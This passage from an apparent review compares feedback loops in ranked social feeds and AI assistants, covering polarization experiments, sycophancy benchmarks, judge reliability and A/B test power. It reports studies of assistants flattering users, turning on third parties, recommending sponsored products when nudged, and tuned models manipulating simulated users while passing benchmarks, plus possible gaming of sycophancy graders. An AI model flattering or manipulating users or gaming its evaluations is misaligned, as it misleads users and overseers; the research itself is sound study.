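Raising the pull of the feed from 50% to 90% makes visits five times as long and removes almost all their value. At 92%, a person who can foresee how the visit will go is better off not opening the app, so engagement rises steadily with the feed's pull and then drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues derive both patterns in their own model, in which people can get very little from long sessions and changes can keep raising engagement until users abruptly quit.

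Higher engagement can be a good sign. If a platform made every later post worth reading, users would stay longer and be glad they did. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the effect on users depends on the direction in which the content changes, and they characterise the cases in which higher engagement fails to help. Since visits can get longer whether or not users benefit, the platform needs other evidence, such as surveys.

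Different user signals probably mix impulse and reflection in different proportions. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) give some evidence of this in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In autumn 2024, they surveyed 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from their feeds. They then computed rank correlations, where 1 means that two lists put the values in the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

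People's own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values that X's ranking amplified among those posts. The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans and again negative for Democrats. X's ranking gave more exposure to posts about following rules, security and tradition, and less to posts about caring for others.

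To find out why, Epstein and colleagues looked at what participants did over the following day. The posts that people favourited or reposted fitted their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The posts they replied to did not, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, perhaps because people often reply to argue.

Replies made up only 6.8% of these reactions, but Twitter's 2023 ranking formula gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. If the ranking model predicted reactions at the rates Epstein and colleagues observed, and all the other reactions were likes, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total score, so occasional arguments could affect a feed more than frequent likes.

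Epstein and colleagues suggest that this can become a loop in which people argue with posts they object to, the algorithm learns from the replies, and it shows them more such posts. The degenerate feedback loops in recommender theory work similarly, but in this one the user's taste need not change. The evidence for the loop is thin. The researchers had labels for 961 reactions from 149 people, perhaps 65 of those reactions were replies, and X may have changed its weights by then. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

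### How much users choose for themselves

Users largely choose the material that ranking algorithms order. Studies reviewed by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although researchers had earlier suspected that YouTube's recommendations led them there step by step. Many older studies found that emotional posts get more engagement but did not account for whom users follow, so the whole pattern could have arisen because people who like emotional accounts follow them.

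*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on X, which allows a rough comparison between choice and ranking. The experiment recorded the first hundred posts that participants would see in X's chronological and ranked feeds. For Democrats, conservative posts made up 5.4% of political posts in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the ranked one. For Republicans and independents, the shares were 52.4% and 54.2%. Ranking raised the conservative share by about two to four percentage points, while the two groups differed by about 45 to 47 points within each feed.

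In 2019, Facebook researchers created three test accounts that engaged only with what the algorithm recommended. Within days, according to CBS News, the conservative account was being directed to the QAnon conspiracy theory and the liberal one saw memes mocking a Republican senator. The researcher running the third account, in India, reported seeing more images of dead people in three weeks than in a lifetime. The tests suggest what a feed may show people who follow only its recommendations, but three such accounts are weak evidence about ordinary users, most of whom have friends and subscriptions of their own.

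Users' choices and the algorithm's ranking are also hard to separate over time, because people follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. Gauthier and colleagues moved some users from the chronological to the ranked feed for seven weeks, then looked at what those users' chronological feeds contained. Posts from conservative accounts were 9 percentage points, or 60%, more common there than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. The exact size of this difference is uncertain because the data come from the small group who installed a browser extension.

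A chronological feed is an imperfect baseline. Most participants in the Twitter audit had presumably used the ranked timeline for years and had probably followed some accounts because it promoted them. If so, posts from those accounts also appeared in the chronological timeline, and comparing the two timelines understates the algorithm's total effect.

### Effects on beliefs and feelings

A feed that shows angrier posts does not necessarily change what its readers think. Researchers have tested for such changes mainly by measuring affective polarization, or hostility toward the opposing political party. They usually ask people how warmly they feel toward each party and compare the answers.

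During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content people saw and lowered their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. Two companion studies cited by Milli and colleagues had similar results. One found that reshared posts brought people more political news without detectably affecting their beliefs, and the other found that like-minded sources were common on Facebook but not polarizing. These results weaken the case that the 2018 algorithm caused political hatred, although Facebook had already begun to change it by 2020.

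Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off might not undo its effects. In summer 2023, they ran an experiment on X without the company's involvement. They randomly assigned 4,965 users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for seven weeks. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some participants and off for others.

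Switching from a chronological feed to a ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no clear effect on opinions. A small sample is unlikely to explain the difference, since the group that started on the ranked feed was three times as large as the group that started on the chronological one.

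The accounts people follow may explain the asymmetry. Users who switched to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists. Those who switched away from it kept following the same accounts, so they still saw the posts they cared about most. This would also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram. But users who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

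It is unclear whether user signals caused this political shift. The ranked feed favoured engaging posts, and its posts had on average nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. It also showed more entertainment, more posts from activists and far fewer from news organisations (11% of posts, compared with 27% in the chronological feed). Conservative posts may have gained because they drew more reactions, or because of some other choice X made. Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects depend on a platform's owner, though an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company.

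Neither switch affected affective polarization. For people who moved to the ranked feed, the combined estimate for polarization and partisanship was −0.004 standard deviations. This seems to conflict with the Twitter audit, in which ranked tweets made people feel worse about their opponents, but the audit measured reactions immediately after people read each tweet, and irritation can fade within the hour. A summer of such reactions apparently had no effect on this measure.

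*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2024) reports a more targeted experiment that did change how people felt about the opposing party. Participants installed a browser extension that checked posts on X in real time for eight kinds of partisan animosity and antidemocratic attitudes. The extension left X's algorithm in place and changed only the position of these posts, moving them up in some participants' feeds and down in others' for a week.

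The two results are compatible if the effect depends on the amount of hostile content. According to the audit, Twitter's ranking added about three hostile tweets in every hundred, along with many changes unrelated to hostility. Piccardi and colleagues changed people's exposure to hostility directly, and their experiment shows that such posts can affect feelings about opponents. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that X's ranking as a whole, in 2023, did not change exposure enough to have a measurable effect. Reranking was tested for only a week, which is too short to show how long its effect lasts.

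According to Milli and colleagues, moving hostile posts down in the reranking experiment did not reduce how much participants liked and shared. If that holds at scale, a platform could show less hostility without losing likes and shares, though time spent and advertising revenue might still fall.

Leaving a platform seems to reduce polarization more than switching off its algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized. This result also fits their explanation, because deactivation removes posts from followed accounts, which a chronological feed keeps.

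All these experiments changed the participants' feeds but left almost everyone else's the same. Politicians and publishers kept writing for the ranked feed, so even a chronological timeline was full of posts designed to do well under engagement-based ranking. If the Polish party described its own behaviour accurately, this indirect effect could be larger than any effect measurable by reordering one person's posts. To measure it, a platform would have to change its ranking for a whole country and observe how people there write. Facebook had already changed its ranking for individual countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, by 2020, so this kind of comparison is technically possible.

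## How the assistant's loop differs from the feed's

Han and colleagues at Meta trace their method of training on hearts to recommender systems, which have long treated clicks, views and likes as noisy but plentiful evidence of what people want. Yet audits of feeds have mostly found more hostility, while trials of assistants have mostly found more warmth. The table lists five differences between the loops that could help explain this. Its last column gives each difference's likely effect on an assistant's drift, compared with a feed's.

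| | Feed | Assistant | Effect on the assistant's drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The ranker chooses among posts that people wrote | The model writes new text | Stronger in the long run, but slower |
| Authors | People learn what spreads and post more of it | There are no outside authors | Weaker |
| Adaptation | The ranking responds to each user's latest clicks | Tuning changes one model for everyone at intervals, and context and memory personalise it | Different: slower, but it reaches every user |
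| Feedback | Clicks are plentiful | Ratings are rare and come from the few who rate | Different: it follows the tastes of those who rate |
| Objective | Mostly predicted engagement | User signals are one reward among several | Weaker, if the other rewards don't also favour agreement |

These effects are inferred from separate studies of feeds and assistants. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) make a similar comparison in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. They expect the loop to be tighter in assistants, because a system that writes its own replies, and can interpret and remember what users tell it, can adapt more closely to each person. They call this a hypothesis about design, not a measured effect.

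### Choosing a post or writing a reply

A ranker can only show what somebody has posted, but an assistant can write something new for a particular user. For example, it can write a contemptuous message about the user's sister on request, using details the user gave earlier. If the user rejects an argument, it can rephrase the argument to answer the objection. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, tuned models encouraged a user to take drugs, in messages tailored to that user's evening.

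A feed selects from a much larger pool. X's system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts per visit, while Meta chose the best of four drafts in its heart trial. Suppose that one item in a thousand has some extreme quality that earns a top score. If items are independent, a pool of 1,700 contains at least one of them 82% of the time, and a set of four drafts only 0.4% of the time. The feed can show the extreme post immediately, but the assistant has to learn to produce such responses over many training steps, while training restrains how far it moves from the base policy. An assistant can therefore probably drift further than a feed, but it takes longer.

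### Authors who learn what spreads

A feed also drifts because feedback changes what people post. Li, Jiang and Liu cite research in which people who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it again, and also adapted to the norms of their networks. The research measured what people wrote, so their feelings may have changed less than their posts.

Ranking can add to this reward. According to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, the formula Twitter published in 2023 counted a reply as much as 75 retweets if the post's author answered it. An author who argued with critics could therefore gain far more reach than one who ignored them.

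Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one doesn't measure how ranking changes what people write. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, ranking raised the share of tweets attacking the other side from about 8.5% to 11.6%. Suppose users noticed that these tweets spread and wrote more of them, until they made up 12% of the chronological feed. If ranking still multiplied the odds by the same factor, it would raise the share to about 16%. A new audit would measure a gap of about four points instead of three, even though the share of attacks in the ranked feed would be nearly twice the chronological feed's original share.

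Unlike a feed, an assistant has no outside authors, which should make its drift weaker and makes it easier to measure. When Meta gave users three versions of its assistant, the comparison covered every change in what the models wrote. But users write half of each conversation, and Li, Jiang and Liu point out that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. For example, someone who has received sympathetic verdicts on three quarrels may describe a fourth in a way that invites another.

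### One model for everyone

A feed ranks posts separately for each user. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) contrasts this with language models, which keep learning from people's preferences while influencing them.

Tuning changes one model that all users share, so some users' tastes affect the responses everyone gets. Meta's tuned assistants said goodbye more often to users in general, most of whom had probably never left a heart reaction. In contrast, when a ranker draws the wrong conclusion from one person's clicks, it mostly makes that person's feed worse.

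A shared model is easier to repair, though. OpenAI replaced its April 2025 update to GPT-4o for all users in about a day. A platform can restore an old ranking model just as quickly, but each user's click history and followed accounts don't change. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, people who left the ranked feed kept following the accounts they had found through it.

### Few ratings and several rewards

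Feeds get some signal from nearly every visit, even if the person only pauses over a post. Hearts for Meta's assistant were rare and clustered in certain kinds of conversation. If companionship made up a tenth of all messages and drew hearts at five times the rate of other messages, it would supply 36% of the hearts. Much of the reward model's training signal about what pleases users would then come from people seeking companionship, and Meta would apply the same model to conversations about tax. Scarce ratings don't by themselves cause drift in any particular direction, so their effect depends on which users give them.

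Users also tell assistants what they fear, want or believe, and assistants can ask for more. Feeds mostly lack this information. What a user writes affects the assistant's next reply, even without a rating.

The other rewards in an assistant's training should reduce drift. OpenAI believes its main reward limited sycophancy until the April 2025 update weakened that reward's influence.

Rewards that don't come from users can also favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from another language model, which graded replies against a written rubric. One set of rubrics emphasised values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and a matching set played them down. After 1,000 training steps, models trained on the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained on the matching set. The researchers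 had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Still, no user rated anything in the experiment, so a company whose assistant becomes sycophantic can't assume that user ratings are the cause.

### Why feeds favour hostility and assistants favour warmth

The most likely explanation is the difference in audience. A post reaches many readers and can attack someone whom many of them also dislike, while an assistant's reply goes only to the person who may rate it. Insulting that person would probably get a thumbs down, and agreeing with them tends to get good ratings.

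*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) describes AI sycophancy as one-way, mostly a reaction to what the user says, and private, so it affects how users see themselves, not their standing with other people. Milli and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more likely to share tweets attacking the other side than tweets praising their own. Standing matters in a feed, where sharing an attack may show friends which side a user is on, but friends don't see a private chat.

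The choice of signal may add to the difference. Suppose that out of a hundred readers, six like a post mocking a politician and two reply angrily. If the ranker predicted this correctly, Twitter's 2023 weights would give the likes 3 points and the angry replies 27. A system trained on hearts would learn only from the six who approved. Feeds also have many hostile posts to choose from, while safety training leaves an assistant with few hostile replies for tuning to reinforce.

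The posts that feeds promote aren't all hostile, either. Milli and colleagues set out to test the theory that ranking favours prestigious, in-group, moral and emotional posts, which would include proud announcements as well as attacks. Ranked tweets made readers angrier, but also slightly happier.

The explanation predicts that an assistant will be warm toward the user and, when the user arrives angry, hostile toward whoever they are angry with. Assistants that validate anger are therefore consistent with it, although they look like a counterexample. OpenAI said the April 2025 update had fuelled users' anger, and Anthropic found conversations in which Claude called people in the user's life monsters. In Anthropic's examples, the target was absent and the user had nearly always asked for a verdict. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, uses the term value-level sycophancy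 for taking the user's side in moral or social dilemmas whatever the circumstances. Most such dilemmas involve somebody else, so taking the user's side can mean turning against that person.

The hypothesis is now rather hard to refute, since agreement with the user can account for both kindness and contempt. But if it is right, tuning on ratings should not make an assistant more contemptuous of people the user mentions without resentment. Researchers could check this in a trial like Meta's by comparing what each version of the assistant writes about third parties in calm conversations.

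Models tuned to write posts are a better test because, like an assistant, they generate text, but they write it for a crowd. When El and Zou tuned two models on the choices of simulated voters, populist language in campaign statements rose in every run. The statements should have become friendlier if generating text were enough to produce warmth. The voters only picked the statement they preferred, so angry replies did not count in a statement's favour. Approval alone can apparently favour some hostility when it is aimed at someone other than the person judging the text.

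When Milli and colleagues sorted tweets by stated preference, attacks on the reader's opponents also remained about as common. The audience therefore probably matters more than the choice of signal. The evidence is thin, because the rise in populist language was small and GPT-4o-mini simulated the voters.

### A feed of generated video

OpenAI's Sora app let people generate videos and browse those made by others. *The Sora feed philosophy* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a feed meant to favour creativity and active participation over passive scrolling. It lists mostly standard feed signals, such as views, likes, comments and requests to see less of something, along with remixes of other people's videos. Unless users turned the option off, OpenAI could also use their ChatGPT history, so what a person had typed privately to an assistant could affect which videos they saw.

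The aim and the signals are compatible, since a platform could weight remixes heavily and views lightly. But OpenAI listed no weights, so one can only guess how far the feed rewarded creativity. OpenAI said it might remove low-quality posts made mainly as engagement bait, which suggests that it expected authors to adapt to the ranking.

OpenAI described these signals as input to the ranking and did not mention retraining the video generator on them. By that description, Sora was a feed whose creators could make videos very quickly. Training the generator on the likes would have joined the two loops, because the system would have learned both what to make and whom to show it to. Sora had closed by 26 April 2026.

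### Language models as rankers

X now predicts users' reactions to posts with a model adapted from xAI's language model Grok-1. *X's algorithm source code drops*, from PPC Land, reports that X removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb, so the model learns from users' engagement history instead. This probably makes the feed more dependent on user signals.

The feed's ranker outputs probabilities and writes no replies, so there is little reason to expect it to flatter users as a chatbot can. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* cautions that Grok's role in ordering the feed is unclear.

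Language models can also recommend items directly. *EchoTrace* (2026) simulates what happens when such a model trains on the results. In each period, some of the items that users consume come from the model's recommendations, and the rest come from records of what real users did. Raising the share of recommended items makes the model depend more on data it helped create.

In *CORAL* (2026), a language model does work that a recommender's engineers normally do. In each cycle, it reads the system's operating data and a record of its past changes and their measured effects, then makes another change within a budget. Engagement rose in A/B tests on two large social platforms. So far, the model has only reallocated resources among the recommender's components and has not changed the ranking logic. Changing that logic would add a second layer of selection on top of the ranker's training. Krueger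 and colleagues found that such a layer can lead programs to exploit changes they cause in their own inputs.

### Assistants that remember

An assistant with memory adapts to each user without any tuning. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how this affects agreement, using 3,298 messages written for invented users. Each message made a false, disputed or unverifiable claim. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation with a different invented user also raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from personal conversation itself, whoever it was with.

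*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also reports more agreement when models had memory profiles, except in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model was poor at building them. Information about the user did not increase agreement in GPT 5.1 either, so the effect may be avoidable.

The models stayed the same throughout, so none of this is drift. But memory could change the effect of tuning on ratings, because notes on a user help a tuned model predict what that person wants to hear, as they did in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. One change to the shared model would then affect each user differently, much as one ranking formula produces a different feed for each user.

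### Advertising beside the answers

Advertising brings clicks into AI assistants. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. In October it announced an expansion to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by then, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*.

Ads in ChatGPT appear below the answer. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matched them to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads. Advertisers bid in an auction that also factors in relevance. Advertisers can pay by the view or by the click, and can have the system optimize for clicks or for later actions such as a purchase, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. A small version of the feed's loop therefore runs alongside the assistant's.

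OpenAI says that the ads do not affect the answers. It also says, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." This promise covers time spent but not daily return, and the growth goal that employees described to the New York Times concerned daily users, so both accounts can be true.

Other companies also build on ordinary advertising systems. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviews official documentation as of May 2026 and finds that Google and Microsoft drew the ads for their AI answers from existing campaigns. Perplexity said that advertisers could not pay to appear among its related products.

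Claims that advertising tilts the answers themselves rest on inference. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, argues that users have no way to audit whether training has favoured a product. Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, has warned of strong commercial incentives, according to the trade publication Communicate. Both are reasons to want an audit, but neither establishes that advertising has changed the answers.

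Experiments show that models would recommend sponsored products if an operator asked. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites a study in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a gentle nudge. The researchers supplied the nudge, so the result doesn't show whether any company gives one. Users can defend against such recommendations with a short prompt. The most effective one cut them by a factor of 47 in ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models.

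*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users described sycophancy as a business decision to keep people engaged, and one compared it to the design of social networks. Others thought it was a by-product of training. Neither group had inside knowledge of the companies, and both could be partly right, since a company that picks the version of an assistant people return to most may get one that flatters them, even if nobody there wanted that.

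Even if ads never influence the answers, they give OpenAI a reason to prefer an assistant that people use more, because more messages leave more room for ads. But OpenAI has said it will not show ads near topics such as health, mental health or politics, so a long conversation about a mental breakdown should earn no advertising revenue, while one about holiday plans can. Advertising therefore gives the company more reason to prolong conversations about shopping than conversations about distress, unless people who come for comfort also use the assistant to shop.

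## How drift is measured

To find out whether user signals have changed a system, a researcher has to choose which two versions to compare and what to count, and either choice can produce a misleading result.

### The same prompts for successive versions

The simplest way to measure drift is to give successive versions of a model the same prompts and score the replies. Any difference in scores then comes from the model or from chance. But the result depends heavily on the prompts and the scoring method, as three widely used tests of sycophancy show.

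- SycEval asks questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputes the model's answer with increasingly forceful rebuttals. The usual score is how often the model gives up a correct answer for a wrong one.
- An opinion test by Perez and colleagues has the user describe their background and beliefs, then ask which of two positions the model supports. The score is how often the model picks the user's side, so 50% is neutral.
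- ELEPHANT, which Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, introduced, covers personal advice. A judge model marks whether each reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance, or accepts a questionable premise. A separate part presents both sides of the same quarrel and counts how often the model tells each party that they are in the right.

ELEPHANT also has a human baseline. In the original study, models accepted the premise of an advice question 90% of the time, compared with 60% for people. The gap was much larger for emotional validation (76% against 22%).

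Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran all three tests on saved versions of three small open models, taken after initial training on text, after training on example conversations, after preference tuning, and at release. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic replies after initial training and at release, with the change in percentage points during preference tuning alone in brackets.

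| | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 65.9 → 42.6 (−5.4) | 78.4 → 67.9 (+3.3) | 59.0 → 45.7 (−5.8) |
| Opinion test | 71.4 → 91.7 (0.0) | 71.6 → 93.5 (+2.2) | 72.1 → 93.5 (+7.2) |
| ELEPHANT | 41.2 → 74.5 (−2.4) | 52.9 → 86.8 (+4.0) | 47.5 → 74.0 (−0.8) |

Between initial training and release, every model became less sycophantic according to SycEval and more sycophantic according to the other two tests. A developer who ran only one of them could therefore get the direction of drift wrong.

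Preference tuning raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. For OLMo 3, the largest late increase on the opinion test (11.7 points) came from a final stage that rewards answers a program can check. Someone who compared only the first and last versions might have attributed the whole increase to preference tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge, however, that larger models wrote many of the example conversations, and that those models had gone through preference tuning. Some of the sycophancy may have come from those models. The results also concern preference data for small research models, so they are weak evidence about thumbs-up ratings in a popular app.

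A fixed set of prompts can only reveal changes that those prompts trigger. For example, the manipulative models trained by Williams and colleagues scored almost normally on public benchmarks. Small differences in wording can also change which model looks more sycophantic. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, found that models give in at different rates depending on whether the rebuttal names a target answer and where the prompt puts its formatting instruction. It is therefore safer to track a model's versions with several wordings.

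### Testing the model and testing the app

Most researchers reach a model through its API, the interface for programmers, while most users type into an app, which may add standing instructions, memory and filters. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a review that found 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on APIs. In April and May 2026, they ran ELEPHANT on four models through both the API and the app, using a thousand forum posts by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong and a thousand two-sided quarrels. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic results through the API, then in the app.

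| | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ChatGPT-5.3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 74 → 89 | 82 → 93 | 96 → 96 | 89 → 90 |
| Avoids direct guidance or criticism | 39 → 61 | 33 → 64 | 75 → 92 | 40 → 46 |
| Accepts the premise | 63 → 59 | 45 → 60 | 63 → 93 | 62 → 63 |
| Tells both sides they are right | 11 → 21 | 22 → 38 | 20 → 45 | 82 → 43 |

The apps were usually more sycophantic than the APIs, but DeepSeek's app was far less likely than its API to side with both parties. Klem and Peters suggest that Chinese norms of social harmony may help explain this exception. But DeepSeek runs both the app and the API, so culture alone can't explain why they differ. The study wasn't designed to identify which feature of an app caused the difference.

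These gaps could easily be mistaken for drift. If a company rewrites its app's standing instructions, the app may become more flattering with no change to the model. A test through the API may also miss a change that users see every day. During the study, OpenAI replaced the default model in ChatGPT, and the researchers had to select the old one to keep their comparison valid. Attributing a change to tuning requires testing each version of the model with the app's other settings held constant.

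### How far judge models agree with people

ELEPHANT uses GPT-4o to judge replies, except in the two-sided quarrels, where the model under test gives a one-word verdict. To check the judge, Klem and Peters had two people label 100 replies for each of the three judged behaviours. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On replies where the two people agreed, GPT-4o's kappa with them was only 0.29 to 0.38.

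Cheng, Yu and colleagues had found agreement of at least 0.65. Their three annotators knew the project, had discussed their disagreements after a pilot, and labelled replies from older models, mostly to different questions. Any of these differences could explain the gap. The two human annotators in the later study also agreed poorly on whether a reply was indirect, with a kappa of 0.36, but agreed more on the other two behaviours.

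An inaccurate judge can hide drift. The published agreement rates imply that both people marked 25 replies as accepting a questionable premise, and GPT-4o caught 19 of them (76%). Both people marked another 58 as not accepting one, and GPT-4o flagged 24 of those (41%). If these error rates stay the same, the measured change is the true change multiplied by 0.76 − 0.41, or about 0.35. A real increase of 10 percentage points would be measured as about 3.5 points.

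A poor judge can also make drift appear where there is none. Suppose tuning makes replies warmer but no more likely to accept a bad premise, and the judge is easily misled by warmth. If its false alarm rate rises from 41% to 50% while the true rate of acceptance stays at 30%, the measured rate rises by about 6 points. A company can guard against both errors by having people label a sample of replies from every version. This seems uncommon, since the review *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) found that researchers mostly measure sycophancy without asking people to judge it.

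### When the measure was also the target

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two measurements of sycophancy. The offline test uses a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic and could draw a bad reply. On this test, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. The online measurement used a random sample of replies from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common in GPT-5's replies to free users than in GPT-4o's, and 75% less common in replies to paying users.

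The online result matters more because it covers ordinary conversations, not just those likely to prompt sycophancy. But OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward during training, and it did not say whether the same grader produced the published results. If so, part of the improvement may come from GPT-5 learning to avoid whatever that grader scores as flattery. OpenAI compared its factual accuracy grader with human judgements and found 75% agreement, but gave no such figure for sycophancy.

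A measure used as the training target can't reveal drift, because it improves whether or not anything has gone wrong. In Meta's trial, the predicted chance of a heart rose with an assistant that said goodbye too early, but it would also have risen with a more helpful one. The evidence of drift came from farewells and follow-up questions, which Han and colleagues had not set out to change.

Choosing between versions has a similar effect even if nobody trains on the measure. Suppose a company tests twenty equally good candidates and the test has a typical error of 2 points. The winner will appear about 3.7 points better than it is because the company picked the one with the luckiest result. The company needs a test that played no part in the choice to find out how good the winner really is.

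OpenAI has applied this principle to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. In each fixed jailbreak test in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. A sycophancy test could similarly use prompts and a grader that were not used in training.

OpenAI's scores are hard to compare over time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compared the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model and added a test of emotional reliance. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that policies, graders and datasets change, so scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. The 0.052 from 2025 therefore can't be compared with a later score to find a trend. To measure one, OpenAI would have to run the old models through the new test, as it does for some of its safety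 comparisons.

Another problem with those safety comparisons is that OpenAI built the prompts around cases where its existing models did badly. If two models each independently fail on a random 10% of prompts, the second will fail on only about 10% of the prompts that the first failed, so it will look ten times safer. On prompts collected without regard to either model's performance, both would fail about 10% of the time.

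### Looking for a preference before tuning

Before training an assistant, a developer can check whether the reward model favors agreement by comparing its scores for replies that agree with the user and replies that correct the user, as Shapira and colleagues did. This check takes few resources, exposes no users to a worse assistant, and isolates the reward from other changes between versions.

The check can miss rare replies that decide the outcome under strong optimisation pressure. If such replies make up one endorsement in a hundred, as in the earlier example, that study's sample of 64 endorsements per prompt has only a 47% chance of including at least one. Shapira and colleagues therefore compared the highest scores as well as the averages, but a developer who plans to apply strong optimisation pressure also needs larger samples.

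Researchers can also examine the preference data directly. Yang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity as it gave agreeing and disagreeing answers to the same questions, and called the average difference a "sycophancy direction". They then measured how far each training example pushed the model's activity in that direction. In all three models' preference data, the chosen replies lay further along it than the rejected ones. The data therefore favoured sycophancy to some extent, even though preference tuning often failed to raise the benchmark scores.

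To check that the direction represented sycophancy, the researchers pushed the models along it. A judge model's sycophancy score for SmolLM3 rose from 23 to 49.5 out of 100, but OLMo 3's rose only from 27.2 to 28.0, so the method is less convincing for OLMo 3. The method also doesn't show that a trait in the data will survive training, since other rewards may suppress it.

### Counting words and scoring tone

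Counting a marker phrase such as "bye" needs no judge and works on millions of replies, but someone has to think of the phrase first. Han and colleagues admit that reading replies by hand and running a sentiment classifier scales badly and misses finer changes. They say this problem is worse with user signals, because users rather than researchers decide what earns a reward. One remedy could be to compare the frequency of every word and phrase in half of the replies, then check the largest differences in the other half to filter out chance findings.

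Sentiment scores detect strong emotion poorly. A common score subtracts the probability that a text is negative from the probability that it is positive, as Klem and Peters did to check the tone of their prompts. A reply that praises the user and rages at their sister could score close to zero, as a bland reply would. The probabilities also reflect the classifier's confidence rather than the strength of feeling, so a mild "glad that helped" may score as high as a declaration of love. To test for drift toward strong responses, researchers should rate the intensity of each emotion separately, as Milli and colleagues did for tweets.

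### How large a change an A/B test can detect

Because an A/B test runs both versions on the same days, holidays and news affect both groups alike. Its weakness is that ratings are rare. If n is the number of prompts in each group and p is the usual chance of a reaction, the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero when the relative change is larger than about

1.96 × √(2 ÷ (n × p))

The smallest detectable change in the reaction rate depends only on the expected number of reactions per group, n × p, where n is the number of prompts and p is the reaction rate. With a million prompts per group and a reaction rate of 0.1%, the expected number is 1,000 and the smallest detectable change is about 9% of that rate.

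In one of the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a 2% share of gameable users was enough for targeting. A subgroup that supplies 2% of prompts has 20,000 prompts and about 20 reactions in each group, so a change in its reactions must be about 62% to be detectable. That figure is slightly too low for an increase, because the formula uses the same reaction rate for both groups. With each group's own rate, as in the intervals that Han and colleagues report, reactions must rise by about 72% or fall by 53%. To detect a 9% change in the subgroup, the company would need fifty million prompts per group.

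Excluding zero is also a weak standard for planning a trial. If the true change is exactly 9%, the result will fall below the threshold about half the time by chance. For an 80% chance of detecting an increase, the true increase must be about 13% overall, and the reaction rate in the subgroup must more than double.

These figures treat every prompt as independent, although Meta randomly assigned users, not prompts. Someone who likes leaving hearts may leave several, and all of them count toward the same version. If each user sends m prompts, the interval should be wider by a factor of

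√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between reactions to two prompts from the same user. With 20 prompts per user and a ρ of 0.05, the interval should be 1.4 times as wide, and the smallest detectable increase grows from 9% to about 13%.

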